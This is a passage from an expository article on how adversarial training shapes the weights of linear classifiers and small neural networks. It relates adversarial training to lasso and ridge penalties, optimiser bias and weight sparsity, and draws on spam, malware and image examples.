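| Original margin | 3 | 1.5 | 0.4 | −0.5 | |
| Loss without attack | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Loss with a shared budget of 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
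| Loss with a budget of 1 each | 0 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 4.6 |

The shared budget raises the total by exactly 1, as the theorem states. Separate budgets raise it by 2.5. An ordinary penalty that counted all four budgets would raise it by 4, but example A has enough spare margin to offset its whole budget, and example B has enough to offset part of its own. This is another instance of the fading penalty.

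Xu and colleagues consider a separate budget for each example too conservative because it allows every example to undergo its worst change at once. With m examples and a budget of c each, the total disturbance can reach mc. They add that when the disturbance is neutral noise, an ordinary regularised classifier often does better than one trained against separate worst cases.

The non-separability condition rules out many of the cases in which weights are hardest to read. The leukaemia data described earlier have so many more genes than patients that some linear classifier will almost certainly separate the training set. When the data are separable, the penalised loss is only an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

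Even so, the theorem matters for comparing robust and standard weights, because a support vector machine trained with a ridge or lasso penalty already has some robustness without adversarial training. If we compare an adversarially trained classifier with a standard one that has no penalty, we may attribute to adversarial training an effect that an ordinary penalty would also have had.

### Very small and very large budgets

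*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* gives the most detailed account of how the weights change with ε, though for regression rather than classification. An attacker can increase the absolute value of the error y − w·x by ε‖w‖∗. Starting from this fact, the paper compares the adversarially trained weights with those of the lasso and ridge regression.

One comparison uses records of 442 diabetes patients to predict a score for how far the disease had progressed a year later from age, sex, body mass index, blood pressure and six blood measurements. Plotting each weight against the strength of the regularisation gives a set of curves called a regularisation path. The path for ℓ∞ adversarial training is almost indistinguishable from the lasso's, and the path for ℓ2 adversarial training closely resembles ridge regression's.

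Multiplying out the adversarial loss shows why. For squared errors it equals

average squared error + 2ε‖w‖* × (average absolute error) + ε²‖w‖*²

If the average absolute error were fixed, everything after the first term would depend only on the norm, and ℓ∞ adversarial training would give the same weights as the lasso for some λ. The paper proves that the match is exact when the model has no constant, the inputs average zero, the outcomes are positive and the weights are small enough that no prediction can exceed its outcome. All the errors then have the same sign, so the average absolute error equals the average outcome. For inputs distributed symmetrically around zero, the match is approximate under looser conditions. There is no general formula for converting ε into λ.

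Adversarial training stops behaving like ridge regression at large perturbation budgets. Ribeiro and colleagues found that under ℓ2 adversarial training, all ten weights fell to zero when ε reached about 0.32, while the ridge weights decayed slowly. Ridge regression penalises the square of the norm, so it shrinks the weights less strongly as they approach zero. The middle term of the adversarial loss contains the norm itself, so it continues to push the weights toward zero even when they are small.

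*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* gives the exact budget at which this happens. All the weights are zero if and only if

ε ≥ ‖Σ yᵢxᵢ‖ / (sum of the absolute outcomes)

where the norm is that of the attack.

At the other extreme, a small budget may have no effect on how well the model fits the training data. When there are more inputs than examples, many weight vectors usually predict every training outcome perfectly. Statisticians call these interpolators. The paper proves that, for every ε up to a threshold computable from the data, adversarial training returns the interpolator with the smallest dual norm. The lasso and ridge regression only approach such a solution as λ shrinks to zero.

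A case with one training example explains the sudden change. Let the outcome be 1 and x have length 1. Under an ℓ2 attack, the best weights are some multiple α of x, so the prediction is α. For α between 0 and 1, the adversarial loss is the square of (1 − α) + εα. This sum is linear in α, going from 1 at α = 0 to ε at α = 1, so its lowest point is at one end. If ε is below 1, the model fits the example perfectly, and if ε is above 1, the weights are zero. Ridge regression instead gives α = 1/(1 + λ), which falls smoothly from 1 toward 0 as λ grows. With more examples, a range of ε values lies between perfect fit and zero weights, but the jump to a perfect fit remains. In simulations with 60 examples and 200 inputs, the jump appeared at the predicted threshold.

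The ℓ1 interpolator fits the training data perfectly, but this can make its predictions on new data worse. In an experiment that predicted a trait of wheat plants from 1,000 genetic inputs, it had clearly higher errors on new plants than the lasso and ℓ∞ adversarial training, each with its best setting. The differences became small as the number of inputs grew. Adversarial training has a practical advantage over the lasso because users can set ε without knowing how noisy the outcomes are and still have a guarantee comparable to the best-known ones for the lasso, which require a λ that depends on the noise.

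The paper proves that the dual-norm formula also holds for classification with any convex loss that never increases as the margin grows. But the match with the lasso and ridge regression relies on squared errors, and the paper leaves extending it to classifiers for future work.

As in regression, the dual-norm formula gives a budget at which all of a classifier's weights become zero. In a classifier with no constant, zero weights give every example a margin of 0, where the loss is equally steep for all of them. A small step v from zero changes the average attacked margin by the average of y v·x minus ε‖v‖*, so no step reduces the loss once ε is at least the attack norm of the average of yx. With labels of +1 and −1, this is the same formula as in regression. If the classes are of equal size, the threshold is half the attack norm of the difference between the class means. In the example with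 101 inputs, an ℓ∞ budget of 1 or more would leave no nonzero weights to interpret.

The interpolator has no exact counterpart, because a classifier can keep lowering its logistic loss after it has classified every example correctly.

### The optimiser as a hidden regulariser

Suppose several weight vectors classify every training example correctly even after the worst attack. Scaling up any of them brings the logistic loss as close to zero as we like, so the loss doesn't determine which one training will approach. That depends on the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights step by step. Researchers call its tendency towards particular solutions an implicit bias.

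In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) work out this preference for a family of optimisers. Gradient descent changes all the weights at each step, in proportion to how much each change would reduce the loss. Coordinate descent changes only the weight whose change would reduce the loss most. They prove that the proportions of the weights converge to those of the smallest weights that keep every attacked margin at 1 or above, with size measured by the ℓ2 norm for gradient descent and the ℓ1 norm for coordinate descent. The proof uses the exponential loss, e^−z, which behaves like the logistic loss at large margins, and assumes infinitely small steps.

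A dataset with two examples shows the effect. The point (2, 1) has the label +1, the point (−2, −1) has the label −1, and the classifier has no constant term. Under an ℓ∞ attack with a budget ε below 1, each step of gradient descent from zero adds a multiple of (2 − ε, 1 − ε) to the weights, while coordinate descent changes only the first weight.

| ε | Ratio of weights, gradient descent | Ratio of weights, coordinate descent |
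|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 : 1 | 1 : 0 |
| 0.5 | 3 : 1 | 1 : 0 |
| 0.9 | 11 : 1 | 1 : 0 |
| 1 to just below 2 | 1 : 0 | 1 : 0 |

Both optimisers reduce the same adversarial loss on the same data, but their weights differ at budgets up to 1 and agree at larger ones. Tsilivis and colleagues show that this pattern is general. The final weights minimise a sum of the optimiser's norm and the attack's dual norm, and the dual norm counts for more as the budget ε grows. At the largest budget for which the training data remain separable, the choice of optimiser no longer affects the final weights.

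In their simulations with 512 inputs, the choice between gradient descent and coordinate descent mattered far more for adversarial than for standard training. When the labels depended on all the inputs, the two methods did about equally well after standard training. After ℓ∞ adversarial training on few examples, coordinate descent's robust accuracy on new data was more than 20 percentage points higher. When only about four inputs determined the labels, coordinate descent was already ahead after standard training, and adversarial training widened its lead. Coordinate descent had no such advantage when the labels depended on many inputs and each example had only a few non-zero ones.

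The way the weights are expressed during training can also affect which classifier results. Tsilivis and colleagues wrote each weight as the difference of two squares, u² − v², and ran gradient descent on u and v. The classifier was still linear and could represent the same decisions, but training favoured a small ℓ1 norm instead of a small ℓ2 norm. Someone interpreting a robust classifier's weights therefore needs to know the optimiser and how the weights were expressed, as well as the attack and its budget.

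Training time also affects the weights. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* that stopping gradient descent early acts like a ridge penalty, which weakens as training continues. Theory that assumes infinitely small steps may not exactly describe real optimisers, which take steps of finite size. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) studies ℓ∞ adversarial logistic regression with large steps.

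Adding an explicit penalty to the adversarial loss can reduce the optimiser's influence. Vilucchio and colleagues calculated the effect of different penalties on linear classifiers with normally distributed inputs, in the limit of very many inputs and examples. Penalising the weights' size in the dual of the attack's norm could improve both robust and standard accuracy considerably more than other penalties, and the choice of penalty mattered more as the attack budget grew. An explicit penalty also stops the weights from growing indefinitely, so the loss has a minimum that training can reach. After that, running the optimiser for longer doesn't change the weights.

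## Do robust weights become sparse or evenly spread?

Either can happen, depending on the attack. Adversarial training lowers every margin by ε times the dual norm of the weights, so it puts pressure on a weight only if shrinking that weight would lower the norm. Take the earlier classifier with 101 inputs, whose strong input has a weight of 1 and whose hundred weak inputs each have a weight of 0.1. The table shows how much the attacker's damage falls, per unit of shrinkage, when one weight shrinks slightly:

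| Attack | Shrinking the strong weight | Shrinking one weak weight |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ε | ε |
| ℓ2 | 0.71ε | 0.07ε |
| ℓ1 | ε | 0 |

Training against an ℓ∞ attack pushes every weight toward zero equally hard, whatever its size, so if an input adds too little to the margin, its weight becomes zero. With an ℓ2 attack, the push weakens as a weight shrinks, so weights become small without reaching zero. With an ℓ1 attack, the push acts only on the largest weight, and the others can grow until they match it without increasing the attack's effect.

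In that example, the strong input averages 1 in the direction of the correct class and each weak input averages 0.2. For three choices of weights, the next table gives the budget at which each attack would reduce the average margin to zero. The last column is the Gini index of the weights (higher means sparser).

| Strong weight, weak weights | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
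| 1 and 0.2 | 0.24 | 2.24 | 5.00 | 0.04 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.21 | 2.09 | 21.00 | 0.00 |

A classifier that uses only the strong input withstands the largest ℓ∞ attacks. Against ℓ2 attacks, the best weights are proportional to the averages, and against ℓ1 attacks, they are all equal. The equal weights withstand an ℓ1 attack of almost 21, but an ℓ∞ attack of 0.21 defeats them. These figures ignore variation between examples. They also describe extreme cases, because at smaller attack budgets training can use inputs that mainly help on unaltered data.

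### ℓ∞ attacks and short lists

Whether an ℓ∞ attack removes an input depends on how strongly the input is associated with the label. To measure this association, Chalasani and colleagues shift each input so that zero lies halfway between its averages in the two classes. The input then averages aᵢ in class +1 and −aᵢ in class −1, and its strength is the size of aᵢ. In the example above, the strengths are 1 and 0.2.

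Their Theorem 3.1 concerns a single step of stochastic gradient descent, which draws a random training example, applies the worst attack to it and adjusts every weight to reduce the loss. With a learning rate of 1, weight i changes by

s × (y xᵢ − ε sign(wᵢ))

where s is the steepness of the loss at the attacked margin. The first term moves the weight in the direction that the input supports. The second pulls it towards zero with a force that doesn't depend on the weight's size.

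The theorem gives the average of this change over all examples. The simplest case is an input that is independent of the others within each class. If its weight is zero, the average change is s̄aᵢ, where s̄ is the average steepness, so the weight starts to grow in the correct direction. If the weight already has the correct sign, its absolute value changes on average by at most

s̄ × (|aᵢ| − ε)

The weight on an input whose strength is below ε therefore shrinks on average, and it shrinks faster the further the strength is below ε. At ε = 0.3, the limit for the strong input is 0.7s̄, so its weight can grow, but the limit for a weak input is −0.1s̄, so its weight shrinks on average. At ε = 0.1, the weak input's limit rises to 0.1s̄, and its weight can grow too. Standard training corresponds to ε = 0, where the theorem does not imply that any weight with the correct sign will shrink.

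The formula is an upper limit because the loss is steepest for low-margin examples, where the input is more likely than usual to point to the wrong class. These examples have the most influence and keep the weight smaller. This effect disappears as the weight approaches zero, where the limit becomes exact.

Chalasani and colleagues analyse one step because the final weights are much harder to describe. But at the weights that minimise the average adversarial loss, no weight can still be shrinking on average, so the theorem implies that an input that is weaker than ε and independent of the others within each class must end with a weight of exactly zero.

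Training may hover near that point without reaching it. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, the average steepness is 0.5 and ε is 0.3. On average, the weight of an input with strength 0.2 rises from zero to 0.01 in one step, then falls by about 0.005 in each of the next two steps, and the cycle repeats.

For correlated inputs, the theorem limits only a weighted average over the group, so some weights may grow while the group as a whole shrinks. Changing an input's units can also push its strength below ε without changing the information it carries. An input missing from the list was therefore weak relative to the budget on the chosen scale, but it may still be relevant.

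Chalasani and colleagues tested the prediction on logistic regressions for the mushroom and Spambase data, and on deep networks for three image datasets. They compared two methods, adversarial training and standard training with an ℓ1 penalty, against standard training with no penalty. The table shows how much each method raised the average Gini index of the attributions, which in a linear model are sparse when the weights are, and how much accuracy it lost on unaltered data.

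| Data | Model | Gini gain, adversarial | Accuracy lost | Gini gain, ℓ1 penalty | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | Linear | 0.06 | 2.5% | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| Spambase | Linear | 0.17 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.1% |
| MNIST | Deep | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Deep | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | Deep | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |

The gain in sparsity on the mushroom data looks small, but the data are sparse, so the attributions were already sparse and had little room to improve. The gain was larger for the spam filter, whose attributions were less sparse to begin with.

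For both linear classifiers, the ℓ1 penalty increased sparsity almost as much as adversarial training did. On Spambase, its Gini gain was 0.02 smaller, but it lost less accuracy. Each row shows only one setting of ε and one of λ, though, and when Chalasani and colleagues plotted a range of settings, adversarial training had a better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, especially on images. Still, someone who only wants a shorter list of features from a linear classifier can get most of the benefit from the ℓ1 penalty alone.

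The ℓ1 penalty did much less to make the deep networks' attributions sparse. In a linear classifier, each input has a single weight, and setting it to zero removes the input's effect on the output. In a deep network, many weights can be zero while every pixel still affects the output through the remaining ones. Chalasani and colleagues conclude that the sparse attributions of adversarially trained networks don't necessarily come from sparse weights.

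A sparse penalty is also not always the best one to add to ℓ∞ adversarial training. Vilucchio and colleagues added a penalty on the sum of |wᵢ|^r to the adversarial loss and calculated which exponent r gave the highest robust accuracy on normally distributed data, with as many examples as inputs. With no attack, the best exponent was 2, as in ridge regularisation. As the attack budget grew, the best exponent fell smoothly towards 1, as in the lasso, so at moderate budgets an exponent in between did better than either. The lasso beat ridge only when the budget was large and data were scarce. Since ridge was better on the same kind of data without an attack, a robust classifier's sparsity is not by itself evidence that only a few inputs matter.

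The attacker's budget can differ between inputs. If the attacker can move input i by up to εᵢ, they can reduce the margin by up to the sum of εᵢ|wᵢ|, so weights on inputs with larger budgets are penalised more. *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation* (2024) uses this idea in a two-step training method. It shows that for generalised linear models, which include logistic regression, weighting the ℓ∞ perturbation becomes equivalent to weighting an ℓ1 penalty as the sample size grows.

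### ℓ1 attacks and even weights

A spammer trying to get past a filter has reason to change as few words as possible, but can add or delete each of those words outright. In *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) model this as an ℓ1 attack, which they call sparse, and they call ℓ2 attacks dense. On an image, a sparse attack leaves scattered specks, while a dense one looks like a slight blur.

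For an ℓ1 attacker, the matching penalty is ‖w‖∞, the largest absolute weight. Weights below the maximum don't add to the penalty, so training can lower the largest weight and raise smaller ones to recover the lost margin. In the example with 101 inputs, halving the strong weight from 1 to 0.5 lowers the average margin by 0.5. Raising each of the hundred weak weights from 0.1 to 0.125 brings the average margin back to 3, and the attacker can now do only half as much damage. If training keeps shifting weight this way until all the weights are equal, the classifier can keep the same average margin with every weight at about 0.14.

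*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) shows that when several weights tie for the largest in magnitude, an ℓ1 attacker does the same damage however it splits its budget among the corresponding input features.

The weights become fully equal only when the penalty is strong. The penalty also makes the classifier harder to interpret, because it does not push small weights to zero. An input that is associated with the label only by chance in the training data can get a nonzero weight without increasing the penalty, as long as that weight stays below the maximum. The reader is left with a long list of weights in which none stands out and some may be noise.

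Demontis and colleagues propose a compromise, the octagonal regulariser:

(1 − ρ)‖w‖₁ + ρ‖w‖∞

The setting ρ lies between 0 and 1. For two inputs, the weight vectors with the same penalty form an octagon, which gives the penalty its name. If ρ is 0.8, raising the largest weight by one unit adds 1 to the penalty, and raising a smaller weight adds 0.2. The small penalty on every weight removes inputs that contribute little, while the extra penalty on the largest weight evens out the weights that remain.

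The comparison covered five support vector machines that differed only in their penalty: ridge (the standard version), lasso, largest weight, octagonal, and elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties. None was adversarially trained in the usual sense. The comparison relies on Xu and colleagues' theorem that training with a penalty is equivalent to training against an attacker whose budget is shared among all the training examples.

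The spam data came from a 2007 collection of about 75,000 emails, each described by which of 200 words it contained. A second dataset had about 5,500 harmless and 6,000 malicious PDF files, described by how often each of 114 keywords occurred. Attackers can easily add keywords to a PDF file, but removing them may break it, so the simulated attack only added them. For each task, Demontis and colleagues drew 1,000 examples, trained on half of them and attacked the malicious ones in the other half. They repeated this five times.

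They measured sparsity as the share of weights equal to zero, and evenness as

E = ‖w‖₁ / (N‖w‖∞)

where N is the number of inputs. Evenness is 1 when all the weights have the same absolute value and 1/N when only one differs from zero. The sparse vector from the earlier Gini example, (0, −1, 9, 0), has an evenness of 0.28, and the even one, (3, −2, 2, −3), has 0.83. When tuning the penalties, Demontis and colleagues rewarded both evenness and sparsity as well as detection, so the resulting weights partly reflect those preferences.

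On both tasks, the classifier trained with a penalty on its largest weight was the most secure as the attacker changed more words or keywords, but its weights were not sparse. The octagonal classifier was reasonably secure with far fewer non-zero weights, so a reader would have a shorter list of comparatively even weights to interpret.

More even weights did not always make a classifier more secure. On the PDF data, the octagonal classifier had less even weights than the standard one but withstood the attack better. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to the attacker being able only to add keywords. Adding a keyword makes a file look harmless only if the keyword's weight is negative, so large positive weights lower the evenness score but don't help the attacker.

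They also altered an MNIST image of a 9 to make the classifiers label it an 8. The largest-weight and octagonal classifiers were more secure against the sparse attack, and the standard and elastic-net classifiers were more secure against the dense one. This result comes from a single image, but it matches the prediction from the dual norms.

### An Android malware detector

Drebin, an Android malware detector, illustrates even weights at a realistic scale. It represents each app by many yes-or-no features, such as whether the app asks for permission to send text messages, and classifies it with a linear support vector machine. It then shows the user which features contributed most to the decision.

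In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) retrained Drebin with an upper and a lower limit on every weight. Limiting the weights has essentially the same effect as penalising the largest one. Their data contained 121,329 harmless and 5,615 malicious apps, and they kept the 10,000 most informative of more than a million features.

They then simulated an attacker who knows the weights and changes the most influential features first. The attacker can add any feature but remove only those in the app's code, because removing others, such as a declared permission, would stop the malware from working. They set the detectors to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless apps.

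| | Standard detector | Detector with capped weights |
|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute weight, on average | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Features changed before detection falls to 60% | 2 | 15 |

The capped detector caught slightly fewer malicious apps when there was no attack. Demontis and colleagues also tried averaging 50 support vector machines, each trained on a random half of the features. This spread the weights less evenly than capping did, with a largest weight of about 1, and gave less protection. It had the best detection rate without an attack, at over 96%. Evenly spread weights stop protecting the detector after enough changes to a malicious app, because the app then has almost the same features as a harmless one and no classifier can tell them apart.

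Demontis and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between security and sparsity, because a sparse classifier is compact but an attacker can evade it by changing a few features. Spreading the weight more evenly also makes individual features stand out less to a reader. One feature, a call that reads the text of an SMS message, had 0.25% of the total absolute weight in the standard detector and less than 0.02% in the capped one. If all 10,000 weights were equal in size, each would have 0.01%.

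If all the weights were exactly equal in size, a detector would count the suspicious features in an app, subtract the number of reassuring ones and compare the result with a threshold. That rule is easy to state, and a person could apply it without multiplying anything, but they would still need to look up whether each feature is suspicious or reassuring. Drebin also couldn't rank features to list the most incriminating ones, because every suspicious feature would contribute the same amount.

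### ℓ2 attacks and shrinkage without zeros

Training against an ℓ2 attack pulls weight i towards zero with a force proportional to εwᵢ/‖w‖₂. This force vanishes when wᵢ reaches zero, as long as some other weight is non-zero. Any association with the label that the other inputs don't already account for, however slight, then moves the weight away from zero again. Unlike ℓ∞ training, ℓ2 training therefore has no threshold that removes inputs weaker than ε. The weights reach zero together, if at all, when ε is too large for the classifier to use any input.

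The list therefore stays long and has no natural cutoff, but it can still have a clear order. The ℓ2 weights in the table near the start of this section have a Gini index of only 0.04 because a hundred inputs had the same average, 0.2. If those inputs averaged 0.001 instead, weights proportional to the averages would have a Gini index of 0.90, although none would be zero. In this simple case, the weights are as uneven as the class averages.

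*Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) finds the same difference between ℓ∞ and ℓ2 by analysing measures of robustness rather than the training process. For linear classifiers with two equally common classes, choosing weights to maximise its measure of ℓ∞ robustness leads to a sparse solution, while its measure of ℓ2 robustness appears unrelated to sparsity.

### The same difference in neural networks

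In a neural network, the gradient of the score with respect to the input, called the saliency map, takes the place of a linear classifier's weights. A small attack of size ε lowers the score by roughly ε times the dual norm of this gradient. ℓ∞ adversarial training therefore acts directly on the ℓ1 norm of the saliency maps, while an ordinary ℓ1 penalty acts on the weights inside the network. This may explain why the ordinary penalty had so little effect in Chalasani and colleagues' deep networks.

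Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, turn this reasoning into a limit theorem for two-layer networks. They study a close variant of adversarial training combined with weight decay, a ridge penalty on the network's weights. The numbers of training examples and neurons grow, while ε and the strength of the weight decay shrink towards zero, with the ratio of weight decay to ε approaching a constant α. A subsequence of the trained networks then approaches a classifier with the lowest possible loss. Among all classifiers with that loss, this one minimises the average dual norm of the gradient plus α times a measure of the network's complexity.

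For a linear classifier under an ℓ∞ attack, the gradient is w everywhere and the sum reduces to

‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂

Lunk and colleagues call this an elastic-net-type penalty, though the usual elastic net squares the second norm. The first term pushes weights to zero, as in the lasso, and the second discourages concentrating the weight on a few inputs. In the limit as ε approaches zero, the penalty affects which classifier is selected only when several linear classifiers tie for the lowest loss on unaltered data.

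In an artificial dataset with two inputs, points in a central square were equally likely to have either label, so every boundary through the square was equally accurate. After ℓ∞ training, the boundary there ran partly parallel to the axes, so along those stretches the decision depended on only one input. After ℓ2 training, the boundary ran roughly diagonally, so the decision depended on both inputs.

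Lunk and colleagues then trained two-layer networks to tell photographs of frogs from photographs of ships, and measured the sparsity of the saliency maps with Hoyer's index:

| Training | Hoyer sparsity |
|---|---|
| Standard | about 0.12 |
| Standard with weight decay | about 0.12 |
| ℓ∞ adversarial | 0.20 |
| Their variant of ℓ∞ adversarial | 0.22 |

Larger networks showed the same trend. On CIFAR-10, the Hoyer sparsity of the gradients rose with the ℓ∞ budget, while increasing weight decay had a minimal effect. ℓ2 adversarial training did not raise it, and larger ℓ2 budgets lowered it slightly. Since Hoyer's index ignores overall scale, the rise under ℓ∞ training can't come from uniformly smaller gradients. In an adversarially trained network for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, most gradient entries were extremely close to zero, but very few were exactly zero.

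### Sparsity by design

If ℓ∞ training produces sparse weights, a classifier that is sparse for some other reason might also be robust. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, tested this by compressing images before classifying them. Ordinary principal component analysis summarises an image as a few numbers, each computed from every pixel. The sparse version computes each number from only a few pixels. A small neural network lost accuracy more slowly under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks with the sparse version than with the ordinary one, on MNIST and on a two-class set of photographs.

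Steunou and colleagues analyze a linear classifier on top of the compressed image. They argue that sparse components reduce the dual norm of the combined weights, and so the damage an attack can do. This helps only if the margin doesn't fall by as much. A classifier built on sparse components can still use every pixel, because a hundred components that each use a different part of the image can together cover all of it.

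Sparsity helped against the attacks Steunou and colleagues studied but made the malware detector less secure, because the attacks were different. Steunou and colleagues' attackers could change every pixel slightly, so fewer of their changes mattered when the classifier used fewer pixels. The malware writer could change a few features completely, which made a detector that relied on only a few features easier to evade.

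A designer can also combine an attack that doesn't produce zero weights with a penalty that does. *Adversarial LassoNet* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added ℓ2 attacks to a network that can use an input only if that input has a non-zero weight in a linear part of the model. A penalty on the linear part determines how many inputs are selected, and the attacks influence which ones. On ColoredMNIST, a set of digits with misleading colours, the selected inputs were 6.3% more reproducible with the attacks than without them, at nearly the same sparsity. On a lung-cancer dataset with 1,264 inputs, test accuracy rose by 5.3%, but that is a difference of about one sample, because the test set was only a fifth of the 87 samples.

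## Why do robust weights on images come to resemble the classes?

In the example with 101 inputs, the best weights against an ℓ2 attack were proportional to the difference between the two classes' averages. When the inputs are pixels, that difference is an image. For example, subtracting the average 7 in a training set from the average 3 gives a blurred image with strokes of both digits. It is bright where 3s usually have ink and 7s don't, dark where 7s have ink and 3s don't, and grey where the two digits agree.

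In *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, Tanay and Griffin use a single angle to explain why robust weights move towards this picture.

### The tilting angle

The tilting angle θ is the angle between the weight vector and the class-mean difference. The weight picture matches the class-mean difference except in scale when θ is 0°, and the two are uncorrelated when θ is 90°.

The ℓ2 distance from an example to the boundary is its margin divided by ‖w‖₂, which is negative for mistakes. Average it over a training set with equally many examples of each class. Because the score is a weighted sum, the average score of a class is the score of its average image. With m₊ and m₋ for the two class means, the average distance is

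½ [(w·m₊ + b) − (w·m₋ + b)] / ‖w‖₂ = ½ ‖m₊ − m₋‖₂ cos θ

The constant b cancels, and the distance between the means is fixed by the data, so training can change the average distance only by changing the tilting angle θ. If the means are 10 apart, the average distance is 5 when θ is 0°, 2.5 at 60° and 0.44 at 85°. The nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each image to the class with the closer mean, has a tilting angle of 0°, so no linear classifier has a larger average distance.

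A boundary tilts because tilting can make the classifier more accurate. Suppose there are two independent, normally distributed inputs. They average 1 and 0.1 in class +1, and −1 and −0.1 in class −1. In each class, the first has a standard deviation of 1 and the second has a standard deviation of 0.05. The second input differs much less between the classes, but it varies so little within each class that it is the better predictor. The most accurate classifier weights each input by its class +1 average divided by its variance, which gives weights of (1, 40). This classifier is right about 99% of the time, compared with 84% for the nearest-centroid classifier. However, its tilting angle is 83°, and its average distance is only 0.12 instead of 1.00.

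Tanay and Griffin use mirror images to show how tilting the boundary affects attacks. Reflecting an example in the boundary reverses the sign of its score but keeps the size, so the classifier becomes as confident of the wrong class as it was of the right one. In the two-input example, the mean of class +1 is (1, 0.1). Reflecting it in the nearest-centroid boundary gives (−1, −0.1), the mean of the other class, while reflecting it in the tilted boundary gives about (0.99, −0.15), which barely changes the first input.

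### Why regularisation turns the weights

The score is ‖w‖₂ times the distance to the boundary, so the length of w decides which examples the loss responds to. When ‖w‖₂ is small, all the margins are close to zero, where the logistic loss is almost a straight line. The average loss is then approximately

ln 2 − ½ ‖w‖₂ × (average distance)

For weights of a given length, the loss is lowest when the average distance is largest, so θ goes to 0°. The hinge loss behaves the same way while all margins are below 1. Every image then influences the weights equally, so the class averages determine the result.

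When ‖w‖₂ is large, correctly classified examples add almost nothing to the loss, and each misclassified one adds about ‖w‖₂ times its distance from the boundary. Training therefore depends mainly on the misclassified ones. It can often correct a misclassified image by putting a large weight on a direction in which the other images barely vary, because this changes their scores very little. Weakening the ridge penalty lets ‖w‖₂ grow, which tilts w towards these directions of low variance.

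ℓ2 adversarial training also puts a limit on the tilt, which follows from the formula for the average distance. Setting w and b to zero gives every example a margin of 0, so the trained classifier's average loss can't exceed the loss at 0. The hinge and logistic losses are convex, so the average loss is at least the loss at the average attacked margin, and that average can't be negative. The average distance must therefore be at least ε, which means that

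cos θ ≥ 2ε / ‖m₊ − m₋‖₂

When the means are 10 apart, the angle is at most 60° with a budget of 2.5 and at most 26° with a budget of 4.5. With a budget of 5, all the weights become zero.

Near the largest usable perturbation budget, ℓ∞ training produces sparse weights that leave most of the image blank, and ℓ1 training gives every pixel a weight of the same magnitude. Only ℓ2 training reproduces the shades of the difference image.

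*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) points to a weaker property that holds for a ridge penalty of any strength. The weight vector is a sum of multiples of the training images, because any other component would increase the penalty without changing any training score. A pixel that is blank in every training image therefore gets zero weight. This removes some noise from the picture of the weights, but it doesn't guarantee a recognisable shape, because multiples of several thousand digit images can add up to almost any pattern on the pixels that vary.

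### Digits, mirror images and a thousand templates

Tanay and Griffin tested their account on MNIST. For each of the 45 pairs of digits, they trained 81 support vector machines on 3,000 images per class, with ridge penalties ranging from 0.1 to 10 million. With the strongest penalties, the weights were parallel to the class-mean difference and the average distance was largest. As the penalty weakened, the training error fell and the boundary tilted. By the time the weights were hard to interpret, the average distance was very small. The test error was lowest at a penalty between these two levels.

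The mirror images changed along with the weights. When the angle is near 0°, a digit's reflection looks like a member of the other class, so a person would agree with the classifier's new decision. As the angle approaches 90°, a person can't tell the reflection from the original. How far the boundary tilted depended on how hard the two digits were to separate. Tanay and Griffin suggest comparing the pair 7 and 9 with the pair 0 and 1.

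A classifier can have a clear weight picture and still classify badly. The average distance doesn't depend on b, so when the penalty is very strong, the training objective barely depends on where the boundary lies between the classes. With the strongest penalty, the classifier of 1s and 8s had very high training and test errors, even though its weights pointed from one class mean to the other.

Karpathy's blog post *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* (2015) shows the same change on photographs. Karpathy trained a linear classifier to tell 1,000 classes apart, using 1.2 million ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Each class has its own 12,288 weights, which form a small colour template. Adding a fraction of the goldfish template to a photograph of something else is enough to make the classifier classify it as a goldfish.

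| Regularisation | Templates | Accuracy | Altered photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Smooth and diffuse | 1.6% | Noticeably different from the originals |
| Weaker (best accuracy) | Noisier | 3.0% | Less different |
| Very weak | Noisy | 2.8% | Virtually indistinguishable from the originals |

All three classifiers did better than guessing, which would be right 0.1% of the time, but the one with the most attractive templates was the least accurate. Readers may be most inclined to trust the templates that classify the photographs least accurately.

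Tanay and Griffin also tried weight decay on LeNet, a small neural network that classifies all ten digits. Raising the weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.1 made the network's filters smoother. An attacker then had to make larger changes to an image to reach the same confidence in a wrong digit, and they judged these changes more meaningful to human observers. They also reported that weight decay seemed to help less as networks became more non-linear.

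### Tilt without overfitting

Tanay and Griffin hypothesise that boundaries tilt because they overfit noisy training examples. But in the two-input example, the weights (1, 40) are the best possible even with unlimited data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) analyse this kind of tilt, which comes from non-robust features rather than noise.

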